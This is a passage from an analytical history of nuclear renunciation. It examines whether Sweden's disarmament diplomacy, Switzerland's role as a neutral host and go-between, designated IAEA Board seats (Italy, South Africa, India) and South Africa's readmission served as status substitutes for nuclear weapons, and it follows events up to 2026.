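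These causes could explain the renunciation without Sweden's reputation, but disarmament diplomacy still mattered in two ways. In 1956 Erlander argued for postponement partly on the grounds that a Swedish decision to build the bomb would complicate the superpowers' disarmament talks. This gained time, which turned out to favour the bomb's opponents. Later the diplomacy gave the bomb's supporters something else to support. Brodén and colleagues describe it as "an exit" from the weapons plans that both sides of the debate could take, and note that politicians of different parties associated it with Swedish technical skill. A conservative who had wanted the bomb to prove the skill of Swedish engineers might find some consolation in their work on test-ban verification.

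The events of 1961 fit this interpretation. Erlander told Undén that year that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and less secure, and the two decided that Sweden should work for disarmament instead. The new policy then made Erlander's conclusion easier for the country to accept over the seven years before it signed the treaty. The disarmament role probably helped Sweden complete its renunciation of nuclear weapons, but is unlikely to have started it.

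### A role that nobody offered

Sweden created its own role as a leader in disarmament. The role was available from 1957 at the earliest and was settled from 1962, well before Sweden signed the NPT. Its standing came from many sources, including fellow delegates in Geneva and the Nobel Committee, and no single government could take it away.

Undén and Myrdal valued Sweden's role as a moral leader in disarmament, but Undén already opposed the bomb. The generals who had wanted it gave way because of budgets and American protection. The people who enjoyed the new status were mostly not the people who had to give something up, which is the problem Ward's work suggests.

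Sweden's material benefits came from cooperating with the United States rather than from its disarmament role. The Americans rewarded that cooperation with missiles and cheap reactor fuel, which also made the bomb harder to pursue, whereas Swedish speeches in Geneva sometimes annoyed them. The disarmament role was strongest from the early 1960s to the end of the Cold War, after which Sweden itself gave most of it up.

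### How the role shrank

Sweden's leadership in disarmament began to decline in 1991, when Maj-Britt Theorin left the post of disarmament representative and the incoming conservative government did not appoint a successor. The Social Democrats did not fill the post either after they returned to power in 1994. In 1995 Sweden joined the European Union, which aligned it more closely with Britain and France.

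Sweden was still active at times. In 1998 it helped found the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that pressed the nuclear powers to disarm, and in 2003 it set up an international commission on weapons of mass destruction under Blix. But the centre-right governments of 2006 to 2014 had other priorities. In 2008, when the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their restrictions, Austria, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland were among those that raised concerns, while Sweden stayed largely silent. Bergenäs thinks it probably wanted to avoid friction with India and the United States. In 2009 Sweden left a group it had helped set up two years earlier to urge the nuclear powers to keep fewer weapons ready for immediate launch. It left the New Agenda Coalition in 2013.

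Margot Wallström, a Social Democrat who became foreign minister in 2014, revived the policy. She restored the post of disarmament ambassador. In 2017 Sweden took part in the negotiations on the ban treaty and voted to adopt it, but later declined to sign. Opponents warned that signing would damage cooperation with NATO, and a government inquiry concluded that it would harm Swedish security. Sweden instead launched the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states seeking smaller steps within the NPT.

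Sweden applied to join NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and became a member in March 2024. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Sweden* records that the country abstained on the annual UN resolution supporting the ban treaty until 2021, then voted against it in 2022. A defence agreement with the United States, in force since 2024, gives American forces access to seventeen Swedish bases. Unlike the Norwegian and Danish agreements, it has no explicit restriction on nuclear weapons, though Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said there should be no reason to store any in Sweden in peacetime.

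In 2025 Swedish newspapers began to discuss whether the country needed its own bomb. Wennstrom, in *Why Sweden needs the bomb*, quotes a leading article in the liberal daily Dagens Nyheter on whether France should protect the whole continent or Sweden should acquire a deterrent, perhaps with its Nordic neighbours. In October the chief of defence, General Michael Claesson, said there was no plan to restart the old weapons programme (Allen, 2025, *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*).

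The government's own policy moved towards relying on other countries' nuclear weapons. Kristersson confirmed in January 2026 that Sweden was talking to France and Britain about extending their nuclear protection. Members of Undén's club would have promised never to allow nuclear weapons on their territory, but in late February the defence minister, Pål Jonson, said that Sweden should allow them in wartime, according to the Warsaw research institute OSW (2026).

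Cooperation with France followed quickly. A joint nuclear steering group first met in Paris on 23 April (Swedish Prime Minister's Office, *Sweden and France held a meeting in the Nuclear Steering Group*, 2026). In October, Swedish Gripen fighters took part in Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear exercise. From 16 to 18 November, aircraft from France's Strategic Air Forces, which carry its air-launched nuclear weapons, trained with Gripens in northern Sweden. The Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur* describes this as the first exercise under the two countries' "forward deterrence" arrangement and says it did not involve nuclear weapons.

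### An abandoned identity or a response to Russia

Josefin Lind, who directs the Swedish branch of an international physicians' movement against nuclear war, regards all this as the loss of an identity. *Sweden's Slippery Slope* (Lind 2026) describes how the official position shifted from no nuclear weapons in Sweden, to no reason to have them, to none in peacetime, and finally to keeping every option open in war. Lind also complains that the debate on NATO was short and that people who asked for more time were accused of serving Putin.

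Supporters of the change reply that Sweden has to plan for the danger from Russia, and that it can accept nuclear deterrence for that reason without approving of the weapons. They also have reason to worry about the United States. Arms Control Today's *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* links the new French policy to fears within NATO that American commitments are no longer reliable. Kristersson and the Danish prime minister still call NATO the foundation of Europe's deterrence and present the French talks as a contribution to it.

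The supporters better explain what happened after 2022. Sweden's disarmament role had never protected it from attack. During the Cold War, Sweden relied on strong armed forces and believed America would help, but it ran down its defences afterwards. When Russia invaded Ukraine, respect for Sweden's record in Geneva could not make up for its weakened defences.

But the threat from Russia doesn't explain Sweden's earlier retreat. Sweden left its post of disarmament representative empty in 1991 and quit the New Agenda Coalition the year before Russia annexed Crimea, then became more active on disarmament in the years just after. Until 2022, the party in power seems to have mattered more than the level of threat, though the Social Democrats also let the post lapse and later refused to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

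NATO membership alone doesn't determine whether a state leads on disarmament. Norway, a member since 1949, hosted the 2013 conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons that began the process leading to the ban treaty. It withdrew from that effort later the same year, after an election brought a right-wing coalition to power.

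## Switzerland and the role of neutral host

Switzerland carried messages between other countries long before anyone thought of nuclear weapons, and continued to do so during the four decades in which its officials studied them. It is a useful check on the other cases because any respect it earned as a go-between in that time can't have been a reward for giving up nuclear weapons, which it had not yet decided to do.

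The Swiss case therefore calls for a distinction between a status substitute and an existing status, which a state already has when it considers giving up a capability. The two are easy to confuse in hindsight. Switzerland today has no nuclear weapons and a fine reputation for peacemaking, so an observer might suppose that it gave up the weapons in exchange for the reputation.

### Messenger, host and mediator

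In diplomacy, "good offices" are a third party's efforts to help others settle a conflict. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) lists three kinds in *Good offices* (2026): protecting-power mandates, hosting and mediation.

When two states break off relations, a protecting power looks after one state's interests in the other, with the consent of both. It passes messages and helps the absent state's citizens. Switzerland had eight of these mandates in February 2026. In the best known, it has represented the United States in Iran since 1980. Diplomats call this mandate the "crown jewel", according to Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster. It gives a small country regular access to two governments that don't have embassies in each other's capitals.

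The daily work is humbler. Laurent Goetschel, director of the Swiss peace institute Swisspeace, told Swissinfo that Switzerland is "essentially a postman". It can also be dangerous. *Switzerland Closes Tehran Embassy as Iran War Widens* (2026) describes how the Swiss ambassador and five staff left Tehran by land in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran, though the mandate continued.

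The role also has a political drawback, because a messenger has to stay on speaking terms with both sides. Franziska Roth, a Social Democratic senator quoted in Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026), blames the mandate for Switzerland's refusal to adopt some of the European Union's sanctions on Iran, and wants Switzerland to give up the mandate. Elisabeth Schneider-Schneiter of the Centre Party thinks wartime is exactly when Switzerland should use it. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because they don't know how much the two governments use the channel.

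Hosting is more visible. Geneva has a large UN office, the headquarters of the Red Cross, and diplomatic missions from nearly every country, so delegations can meet there without much preparation. But a host has little say in what its guests decide. Diplomats negotiated much of the NPT in Geneva in the 1960s, but Switzerland, which did not join the UN until 2002, had no seat at the talks and learned about them partly from the Swedes.

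A mediator has more influence than a host, because it helps work out the terms. In 2016 Mozambique's government and opposition asked Switzerland to mediate, and they reached a peace agreement three years later. Mediation takes expertise and patience, and most of it happens in private, so a mediator may wait years for public credit.

### Seeking the bomb did not cost Switzerland the role

Switzerland first acted as a protecting power in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, when it looked after the interests of Bavaria and Baden in France. By 1943–44 it held 219 mandates for 35 states, according to Swissinfo. The winners of the Second World War associated neutrality with cowardice and profiteering, and did not invite the neutrals to the founding conference of the UN. Swiss standing recovered in the early 1950s, once the two Cold War blocs needed places to meet.

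The Swiss government's interest in a nuclear bomb dates from 1945. The following June it appointed a commission to study nuclear energy, and the responsible minister, Karl Kobelt, told parliament that there were no plans for nuclear weapons. In *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament*, the government's own military historian, Stussi-Lauterburg (1996), calls this a rather liberal interpretation of the commission's secret instructions.

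In July 1958 the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, said publicly that the army should have the most effective weapons available, including nuclear ones. Opponents forced two referendums. On 1 April 1962 voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons by 537,138 to 286,895, and in May 1963 they rejected a proposal that any decision to acquire the weapons should require a popular vote. The results left the government free to build nuclear weapons but did not commit it to doing so.

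The Soviet news agency TASS criticised the 1958 declaration, and the New York Times reported that the Swiss would seek atomic weapons. Yet in 1961, according to Swiss Review, Switzerland began representing the United States in Cuba. The American Swiss Foundation also counts the Evian Accords, which ended the Algerian war, among Switzerland's successes as a mediator. The accords came two weeks before the first nuclear referendum.

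Hosting conferences even helped Switzerland's nuclear programme. The United States flew a working reactor to Geneva for an international conference on atomic energy in 1955, and a government-supported consortium of Swiss companies bought it and had it running two years later.

So other governments trusted Switzerland as a go-between without asking it to renounce nuclear weapons. They might have been less comfortable with a finished Swiss weapon, especially after the NPT had made new nuclear states disreputable. But the Iran mandate of 1980 also came while a Swiss committee was studying the nuclear option, which it continued to do until 1988.

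### A scandal over fighter aircraft

The turning point was a dispute about money and trust. In 1961 the government had asked parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 French Mirage fighters, which could also have carried a Swiss nuclear bomb. On 24 April 1964 it asked for another 576 million. The same day, the chief of the general staff requested 20 million francs to look for uranium in Switzerland and to study enrichment and weapons design.

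His timing was very bad. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the government had misled parliament about the aircraft, and the order shrank to 57. In June the Federal Council agreed to pay for only one nuclear expert.

Cost alone doesn't fully explain this. Planners had estimated that a bomb programme based on enriched uranium would cost 720 million francs over 35 years, less than the original price of the aircraft, and that one based on plutonium would cost 2.1 billion. But parliament had just seen a defence estimate rise by two thirds, so it had little reason to trust another.

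Switzerland's other difficulty was getting uranium. In 1965 Canada backed out of a contract to supply it and France broke off negotiations, because both wanted a guarantee that Switzerland would use it only for civil purposes. Swiss electricity companies were also turning to American light-water reactors and worried about getting fuel for them if Switzerland stayed outside the NPT. The Swiss National Museum's *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019) gives more weight to pressure from the superpowers, which it says obliged Switzerland to sign. The two explanations overlap, because the superpowers had hinted that countries outside the treaty might have trouble buying uranium and power plants. Switzerland signed in November 1969 and ratified on 9 March 1977.

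### The committee that outlived its purpose

Only the committee on nuclear questions remained, which the defence ministry had set up in April 1969. It aimed to keep Switzerland a "threshold" state, one with enough knowledge to build a bomb if circumstances changed. The committee was concerned about a German bomb and the collapse of the NPT, so this was mainly a security precaution.

The committee had few resources. Stussi-Lauterburg puts its total budget for 1970 to 1972 at 67,949 francs, including the pay of two scientists. Members discussed several times how Switzerland might buy and store natural uranium. They were apparently unaware that the state already had five and a half tonnes at a powder factory in Wimmis, although a popular magazine had reported on the stock in 1958. The government placed the uranium under international safeguards in 1981.

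At the end of 1985 the chairman, Gérard de Loës, wrote to the defence minister, Jean-Pascal Delamuraz, asking the government to confirm officially that it wished to remain a threshold state. The minister's cool response disappointed him, and he began to talk of closing the committee. In 1987 a member of parliament, Paul Rechsteiner, asked whether the committee still existed and, if so, why. Its members then voted to dissolve it, with one abstention, and the minister Arnold Koller approved the dissolution on 1 November 1988. Stussi-Lauterburg mentions no foreign government that offered Switzerland anything in return.

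### Whether neutral standing made renunciation easier

A more modest claim could still be true, which is that a state already secure in one kind of status has less to lose by giving up the chance of another. Prosser's pathway for middle states implies much the same about Switzerland, at least once the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons had taken hold.

Switzerland's reputation as a neutral recovered in the 1950s, but its interest in nuclear weapons was strongest between 1958 and 1963. The timing in this period therefore doesn't support the claim that a good reputation as a neutral reduced the appeal of the bomb.

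One reason is that neutrality was an argument for the bomb as well as against it. A neutral country has no allies to defend it, so supporters said it needed the best weapons it could get, and the 1958 declaration named protecting neutrality as one purpose of such weapons. Opponents appealed to Switzerland's humanitarian tradition instead. The foreign ministry had someone examine whether international law might require a neutral country to acquire nuclear weapons, but the answer was inconclusive.

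It also mattered who took part in the debate. The foreign ministry, which was most involved in the host role, was not represented on the 1946 commission at first, and soldiers and physicists largely ran the debate without it for twenty years. Ward's objection applies here as it did in Sweden.

By the late 1960s the foreign ministry had more say. Willy Spühler, the foreign minister, saw the NPT as a contribution to détente between the superpowers, and his ministry thought a neutral ought to support such efforts. His officials also feared isolation and possible sanctions if Switzerland refused to sign. Sweden had already signed and was calling it the duty of a neutral. Switzerland's reputation probably did count in favour of the treaty at this stage, but only because staying out would have damaged it, which does not mean that the reputation made up for the loss of a bomb.

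The Mirage affair had stalled the project several years earlier. Lack of money and trust best explains why the work slowed in 1964, and worries about fuel and foreign pressure explain much of the decision to sign. Détente mattered most at the end. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, and Stussi-Lauterburg thinks the new mood made the committee doubt its own usefulness. Hosting affected the outcome at that point, but through what the two leaders achieved rather than the prestige of hosting them.

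### Bürgenstock and the competition

Switzerland has played this role for more than 150 years, but the role depends on other governments continuing to ask. No single state can end it, though any state can choose another intermediary. In 2023 China brokered the restoration of relations between Iran and Saudi Arabia. Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* (2026) points out that Switzerland had been the protecting power for both countries and played no part in the deal.

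The talks of June 2026 show that Switzerland still has a role as a neutral host, though it now shares that role. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June, and four days later their delegations met at Bürgenstock, a resort above Lake Lucerne, to discuss how to carry it out. Vice-President J. D. Vance led the American delegation, and the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, led the Iranian one. They talked through the night and agreed on a high-level committee and a roadmap towards a final agreement within 60 days, according to the FDFA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the USA and Iran* (2026).

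Switzerland provided the venue, sent soldiers to help guard it and closed the airspace above it, while Qatar and Pakistan mediated. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, so a state evidently doesn't have to renounce nuclear weapons to be accepted as a mediator.

The material benefits Switzerland gets from this role are hard to identify. The foreign ministry offers its help only where it thinks this serves Swiss interests, but it counts peace and stability abroad among those interests. President Trump accused Switzerland of prospering at America's expense even though it had represented American interests in Tehran for more than four decades.

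### The charge that Switzerland is no longer neutral

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions. That August, Russia turned down a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland had lost its neutral status. The Swiss government replies that neutrality forbids it to give military help to either side in a war but allows economic sanctions.

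The damage seems real but limited. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group thinks the sanctions may have made Iran afraid to leave money in Switzerland, in case the Swiss froze it. But Iran's ambassador in Geneva said in 2026 that Switzerland still played a constructive role when other European countries had lost theirs (Swissinfo, 2026). Even Russia kept using some Swiss services. The Swiss foreign ministry still listed itself as the protecting power between Russia and Georgia when it took on mandates for Mexico and Ecuador, which broke off relations in 2024 (FDFA's *Switzerland takes on protecting power mandate for Mexico and Ecuador*).

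On 27 September 2026 Swiss voters rejected a proposal that would have imposed a stricter form of neutrality, ended the sanctions on Russia and limited cooperation with NATO (Ruberry, 2026, *Swiss vote down neutrality measures*; Zoria, 2026, *Swiss voters crush neutrality initiative that would have ended sanctions against Russia*). The billionaire politician Christoph Blocher backed the proposal, but about 70 per cent voted against it.

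## Seats on the governing board of the nuclear agency

Other governments can offer a state a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors, because a written rule creates the seat and they decide who gets it. Sweden and Switzerland, by contrast, built their roles for themselves. At least one government, Italy's, tried to get a board seat in return for accepting the NPT.

### Two ways onto the Board

The Board has 35 members and runs the agency between the annual meetings of the General Conference, where every member state has a vote. Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, its founding charter, provides two ways to join the Board.

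The outgoing Board fills thirteen designated seats each year. Ten go to the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials" (chiefly uranium). The Statute divides the world into eight areas, and if none of the ten comes from an area, that area's most advanced member also gets a designated seat. In practice this adds three states, one each from Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific.

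The General Conference elects the other 22 members to two-year terms. Latin America gets five seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and the other two eligible areas one each. The remaining two seats move between areas. North America has no elected seats, since the United States and Canada both hold designated ones.

An elected member normally has to step down after its term, but the Board can designate the same state every year without limit. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history drawn from the agency's archives, quotes a 1969 American remark that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members".

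Continuous membership brings power. The Board chooses the agency's director general, subject to the General Conference's approval, and judges whether states have met their safeguards obligations. In September 2026 it referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Financial News, *IAEA Board Refers Iran to UNSC for the First Time*, 2026). Any NPT party on the Board can also block an amendment to that treaty. An elected member has this veto for two years, but a non-nuclear state with a designated seat has it for as long as the Board continues to designate it.

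The seat also confers visible rank, because the Statute describes its holder as one of the most advanced members. But governments have never agreed on how to measure advancement. In 1988 a working group tried six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, nuclear power and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor was enough. An expert group in the 1990s broadly agreed on criteria for designation but not on how to weigh them, so the sitting members decide for themselves which states are advanced.

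### Objections before the agency existed

Twelve countries drafted the Statute in Washington in 1956, and others commented on it. Denmark warned that reserving seats for the main producers of nuclear material could create "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". India feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board, and compared this to colonial rule. Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it.

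The next year India joined the first Board in a designated seat, as the most advanced state in South Asia. Twenty years later Egypt got a designated seat without showing that it was the most advanced state in its region.

Sweden was also on the first Board, as a supplier of technical assistance, a category the agency later abolished. This seat, like Sweden's later place in Geneva, came too early to be a reward for renunciation.

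### Italy asks for a permanent seat

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Within weeks, states without nuclear weapons held a conference in Geneva and asked for a Board that better represented developing countries. The IAEA's General Conference then told the Board to review Article VI of the agency's Statute. Italy had already begun campaigning to change the article, for a different reason.

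Italy served on the Board for only two years in every six. The NPT would put the entire nuclear industries of Italy and West Germany under inspection. Fischer, who worked at the agency for more than twenty years, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that each country thought this justified a permanent seat. They expected to undergo most of the inspections along with Japan and Canada, which already had seats that were permanent in practice. Fischer also mentions half-secret talks among French, German and Italian politicians that had suggested Italy and West Germany might acquire the bomb. Other governments therefore had good reason to want both countries in the treaty.

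The Italian foreign ministry (MAE) did more than appeal to fairness. According to an internal memo of 20 September (MAE, 1968), it instructed its embassies in London and Washington to remind the British and American governments that Italy had received general assurances during the treaty talks of support for its interests in the agency. The embassies were also to stress that a favourable answer about the seat could speed up Italy's ratification of the NPT.

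The Americans were reluctant because they worried that other countries would make similar requests, that a larger Board would work less well, and that a change might upset a balance that favoured Western interests. Under Secretary Rostow instead suggested a permanent consultative committee on NPT matters, with Italy and West Germany as permanent members. Italy replied that this was not a valid alternative, partly because the committee would not affect the Board's power to decide. Italy evidently wanted influence as well as recognition, although a committee created to placate two applicants for Board seats might not have conferred much status either.

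Ambassador Roberto Ducci led Italy's campaign to raise the number of seats for the world's most advanced states from five to nine. The Soviet Union objected because it did not want West Germany to become a permanent member before ratifying the NPT and accepting safeguards. Moscow was in effect willing to consider the seat as a reward for taking those steps, while Italy wanted it beforehand. Pakistan proposed that any permanent seats should go to the nuclear-weapon states, but found little support.

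In 1970 the General Conference approved the substance of the Italian plan by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. The amendment took effect on 1 June 1973 and enlarged the Board from 25 members to 34. Italy and West Germany held designated seats that September and joined the NPT in May 1975.

A board seat is the clearest inducement in the record, but the evidence is stronger for Italy than for West Germany. The Italian memo explicitly connects the seat with ratification, though it does not record a firm promise of one from Washington or London. Fischer's account shows that West Germany claimed a seat because of the burden of inspection, but not that it made its consent depend on getting one.

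It is also unclear whether the seat changed anything. Ratification came almost seven years after the memo and nearly two years after Italy took its seat. The two countries and their partners in Euratom, the European nuclear community, were negotiating a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that they signed only in 1973, which could explain some of the delay.

The seat also had practical value, because a country with inspectors in its plants would want a say in how the inspectors work, even if nobody outside the Board knew about it. Italy's request therefore doesn't prove that status alone could have won its consent.

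Italy held its seat only briefly. In the early 1980s the Western European states below the top rank agreed to rotate the seat among Belgium, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, and Belgium replaced Italy in 1983.

### A quick seat for China and a long wait for others

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected seats on the Board. They calculated that just over a fifth of members from Africa and from the Middle East and South Asia sat on it, compared with more than 30 per cent in every other area (IAEA, *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute*, 1977). Britain doubted that a larger Board would be efficient. The United States argued that technical advancement and financial contributions should count alongside geography. Niger replied that the two under-represented areas included the main producers of uranium.

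The argument went on for 22 years. Yet in 1984 the Board agreed unanimously, without discussion, to recommend another designated seat for China, which had just joined the agency. China had been testing nuclear weapons for twenty years and had not yet joined the NPT. It took its seat that year, although the amendment did not enter into force until 1990.

The campaign for more elected seats led to a 1999 amendment that would give the Board 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. It has not entered into force because two thirds of the agency's members must accept it, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. The required number also rises as new states join. It grew by 24 between 2007 and 2025, or more than one a year. Acceptances grew by only eight between 2017 and 2025, or about one a year, and at these rates the amendment would never take effect.

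Meanwhile, the Board has come to include a smaller share of the agency's members. In 1983, Egypt presented the figures for the first three years listed below. The last membership figure is calculated from the two-thirds threshold of 120.

| Year | Agency members | Board members | Share on the Board | Designated seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% | 13 |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% | 13 |
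| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% | 12 |
| 2025 | about 180 | 35 | 19% | 13 |

Most of the decline in the share of member states with a Board seat came after 1973, as membership grew by about three quarters and the Board gained one seat. Even the 1999 amendment would raise that share only to 24 per cent. If the roughly 167 states without designated seats took equal turns in the elected seats, each would serve two years out of every fifteen.

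A designated seat is a positional good, and it has become more exclusive. In 1957 more than a fifth of the agency's members had one, compared with about 7 per cent now. The states that hold these seats have little reason to hurry to enlarge the board, and Mayhew finds that developed countries have generally resisted or slowed enlargement. But self-interest can't fully explain the delay, since many of the states that haven't accepted the amendment would gain from it.

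### How South Africa lost its seat and got it back

South Africa helped draft the Statute and held a designated seat from 1957, as the most advanced state in Africa and the Middle East. According to Fischer, the seat was safe while those two regions formed a single area, because the only credible alternative was Israel, which the Arab members would not accept. The 1970 amendment made Africa a separate area, which South Africa opposed because it opened the way for another African state.

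By then many governments objected to South Africa's presence on the Board. At its September 1976 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, the General Conference asked the Board to review South Africa's designation. The resolution, in the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), condemned apartheid and declared that the regime had no claim to represent Africa. It also noted that South Africa did not cooperate with the rest of the continent on nuclear energy, but it did not mention nuclear weapons.

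In June 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt by 19 votes to 13, with one abstention. Egypt had a very modest nuclear programme and produced no uranium, so it was a strange choice under the Statute's test. Fischer calls it a "patently political decision", though he thinks revulsion against apartheid made South Africa's removal inevitable sooner or later. In 1979 the General Conference, meeting in New Delhi, also rejected the South African delegation's credentials.

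South Africa still completed six bombs after losing its seat. Prosser's theory would predict that isolation made the bombs more attractive, though losing the seat was a small part of the country's isolation.

South Africa later destroyed its bombs and joined the NPT in 1991, but neither step restored its seat. The General Conference invited it to resume all its activities in the agency only in September 1994, after the country's first democratic election. In that resolution (IAEA 1994), the Conference credited South Africa with helping to bring about an African nuclear-weapon-free zone by dismantling its programme, welcomed the new government as representing all the country's people, and asked the Board to review the designation. South Africa regained the seat in 1995, with Egypt's agreement.

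The seat was therefore partly a reward for disarmament, but the end of apartheid probably mattered more. Apartheid was the stated reason for taking the seat away, and South Africa did not return to the Board until four years after it joined the NPT. South Africa had also held the seat before it built any weapons, so the Board was restoring an old status rather than granting a new one.

*International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a page from the foreign ministry (DIRCO), attributes South Africa's designated seat, the only one for Africa, to "the country's advanced nuclear infrastructure". Much of that infrastructure remained after South Africa gave up its bombs. The ministry's explanation does not mention disarmament or democracy.

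### A rule that rewards industry

India tested its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. At the Board's June meeting, every governor who spoke, except India's, expressed concern, but nobody suggested condemning the test. India kept its designated seat, which the 1973 enlargement had moved from the regional group to the group of the world's nine most advanced states. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* lists India on the Board for 2025–26.

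Sweden and Switzerland had both signed the NPT by 1973, when they sat on the Board as elected members. Because of their nuclear industries, they were later given turns in a designated seat, a place reserved for leading nuclear states. Fischer remarks that several of the countries sharing that seat afterwards turned against nuclear power, but showed few signs of embarrassment at still accepting it.

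Argentina and Brazil had an even better arrangement. In 1962 Argentina challenged Brazil's designation for the third time, and a panel of three experts could not decide which country was more advanced. The two countries agreed to alternate in the designated seat, with the other taking one of Latin America's elected seats, so that both would always be on the Board. They kept this privilege throughout their years outside the NPT, so renunciation in 1990 could not have earned them their seats.

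There is a sensible case for choosing members this way, because the agency depends on the technology and cooperation of advanced states. India itself argued in 1969 that these states' continuous participation had to be balanced against geography. Canada, Japan and Germany rank alongside nuclear-armed states because of their civil nuclear industries, so a technically advanced country can gain this standing without a bomb. For such a country, the seat can work as a status substitute, even if nobody intended it as one.

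It does much less for a state that gave up weapons but lacks support in the relevant regional group. The Statute does not say which states belong to which area, and the groups decide whom to admit. A state that no group accepts cannot stand for election. Diplomats call these states "arealess", and there were twelve in September 2026. The 1999 amendment would require a list placing every member in an area, but even a draft has become politically sensitive because Arab states refused to accept Israel into the Middle East group. In *Restoration of Sovereign Equality in the IAEA*, South Africa's ambassador, Molekane, called the exclusion of such states "both unjust and irrational" and urged African governments to ratify the amendment.

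Kazakhstan was one of the excluded states for about thirty years. It could not be a candidate, although it had given up its Soviet warheads and mined more uranium than any other country. In 2025 it pressed for a decision by nominating itself for the Far East's seat against the Philippines, whose turn it apparently was. After negotiations at the General Conference, the Philippines took the seat and the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan unless a member objected by November. None did, so Kazakhstan can now compete for the area's one regular elected seat, which it would have to leave after two years.

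## South Africa's return to diplomacy and its part in extending the treaty

In September 1988, while South Africa still had nuclear weapons, someone senior in its foreign ministry wrote an unsigned memorandum arguing against them. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, think the writer was either the foreign minister, Pik Botha, or the ministry's top official, because they were the only two from the ministry on the committee that ran the programme. The writer thought South Africans would be prouder if their country became respected abroad, "thereby taking its rightful place as a leader within the nuclear family".

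That sentence treats two kinds of status, readmission and leadership, as one. Readmission ends a state's isolation and makes it an ordinary member of international society again. Leadership is closer to rank, and gives a state a recognised part in shaping what other governments decide. South Africa gained both in the 1990s, from different people and for different reasons.

### Why the government gave up its bombs

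The apartheid government's plan for its nuclear bombs, adopted in 1978, was largely diplomatic. At first, the government would leave other countries unsure whether it had the bombs. If an enemy threatened South African territory, the government would privately tell the United States and others about them, hoping they would intervene. If they did not, it would announce the bombs publicly and perhaps test one. The enemy it had in mind was the Soviet Union, which was backing Cuban troops in Angola, where South African forces had been fighting since 1975.

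By the end of the 1980s this danger had mostly passed. An agreement signed in New York on 22 December 1988 gave Namibia independence from South Africa and started the withdrawal of Cuban and South African forces. Mikhail Gorbachev was also reducing Soviet support for liberation movements in the region. The state arms company, Armscor, lost interest in nuclear weapons. President P. W. Botha, who had favoured the military over the foreign ministry, had a stroke in January 1989 and resigned in August. His successor, F. W. de Klerk, ended the programme that November.

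Peace explains why South Africa no longer needed the bombs, but a government can keep weapons it doesn't need. De Klerk may have had at least two other reasons to get rid of them.

Isolation was one reason South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons. De Klerk later recalled that Pik Botha urged him to improve relations with the world by releasing Nelson Mandela and by dismantling the weapons and joining the NPT. The 1988 memorandum is better evidence because it was written privately and before the decision, but most of its arguments were practical. It argued that Africa offered few sensible targets, that the bomb had not stopped guerrilla attacks or sanctions, and that confirming the bomb's existence might provoke the superpowers into striking first.

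The other reason was the prospect of an African National Congress (ANC) government inheriting the weapons. Niel Barnard, then head of the intelligence service, later called this an important reason and said he had worried about Mandela's closeness to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi. Waldo Stumpf, who helped run the dismantlement, denied that it was the deciding factor for de Klerk, who never mentioned it. But according to a foreign ministry note from November 1989, the state's Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to join the NPT quickly because the ANC might soon take power. The government also destroyed about 12,000 documents on the programme, according to South African History Online. This would have made it harder for any successor to rebuild the weapons.

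These motives are compatible, and de Klerk's government gave more than one in public. In June 1991, it announced that it would sign the NPT and said it was seeking its "rightful place in the world community", a phrase close to the one in the 1988 memorandum. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that de Klerk, in a separate statement, attributed the decision to a reduced threat. The reduced threat probably made disarmament possible, and the wish for readmission is the best-documented reason for going through with it. Fear of the ANC clearly influenced some officials, but nobody has shown that it influenced de Klerk.

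### Readmission depended on ending apartheid

Dismantling the bombs could not raise South Africa's standing at first, because hardly anyone knew about them. Until de Klerk disclosed them in March 1993, other governments could credit the country only for joining the treaty.

Inducements to disarm should be considered separately from inducements to join the treaty. In *Birth of a norm champion*, Onderco and Van Wyk (2019) report archival evidence that the Atomic Energy Corporation expected to get nothing in exchange for accession. But by 1990 the government was bargaining, and it delayed signing partly because it hoped to resume full participation in the IAEA and work with other African countries on nuclear technology. It also feared that right-wing South Africans would call signing a sell-out. Britain told it that European countries would probably lift their ban on nuclear cooperation if it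 signed. That was an inducement to join the treaty, but de Klerk had ordered the bombs destroyed more than a year before.

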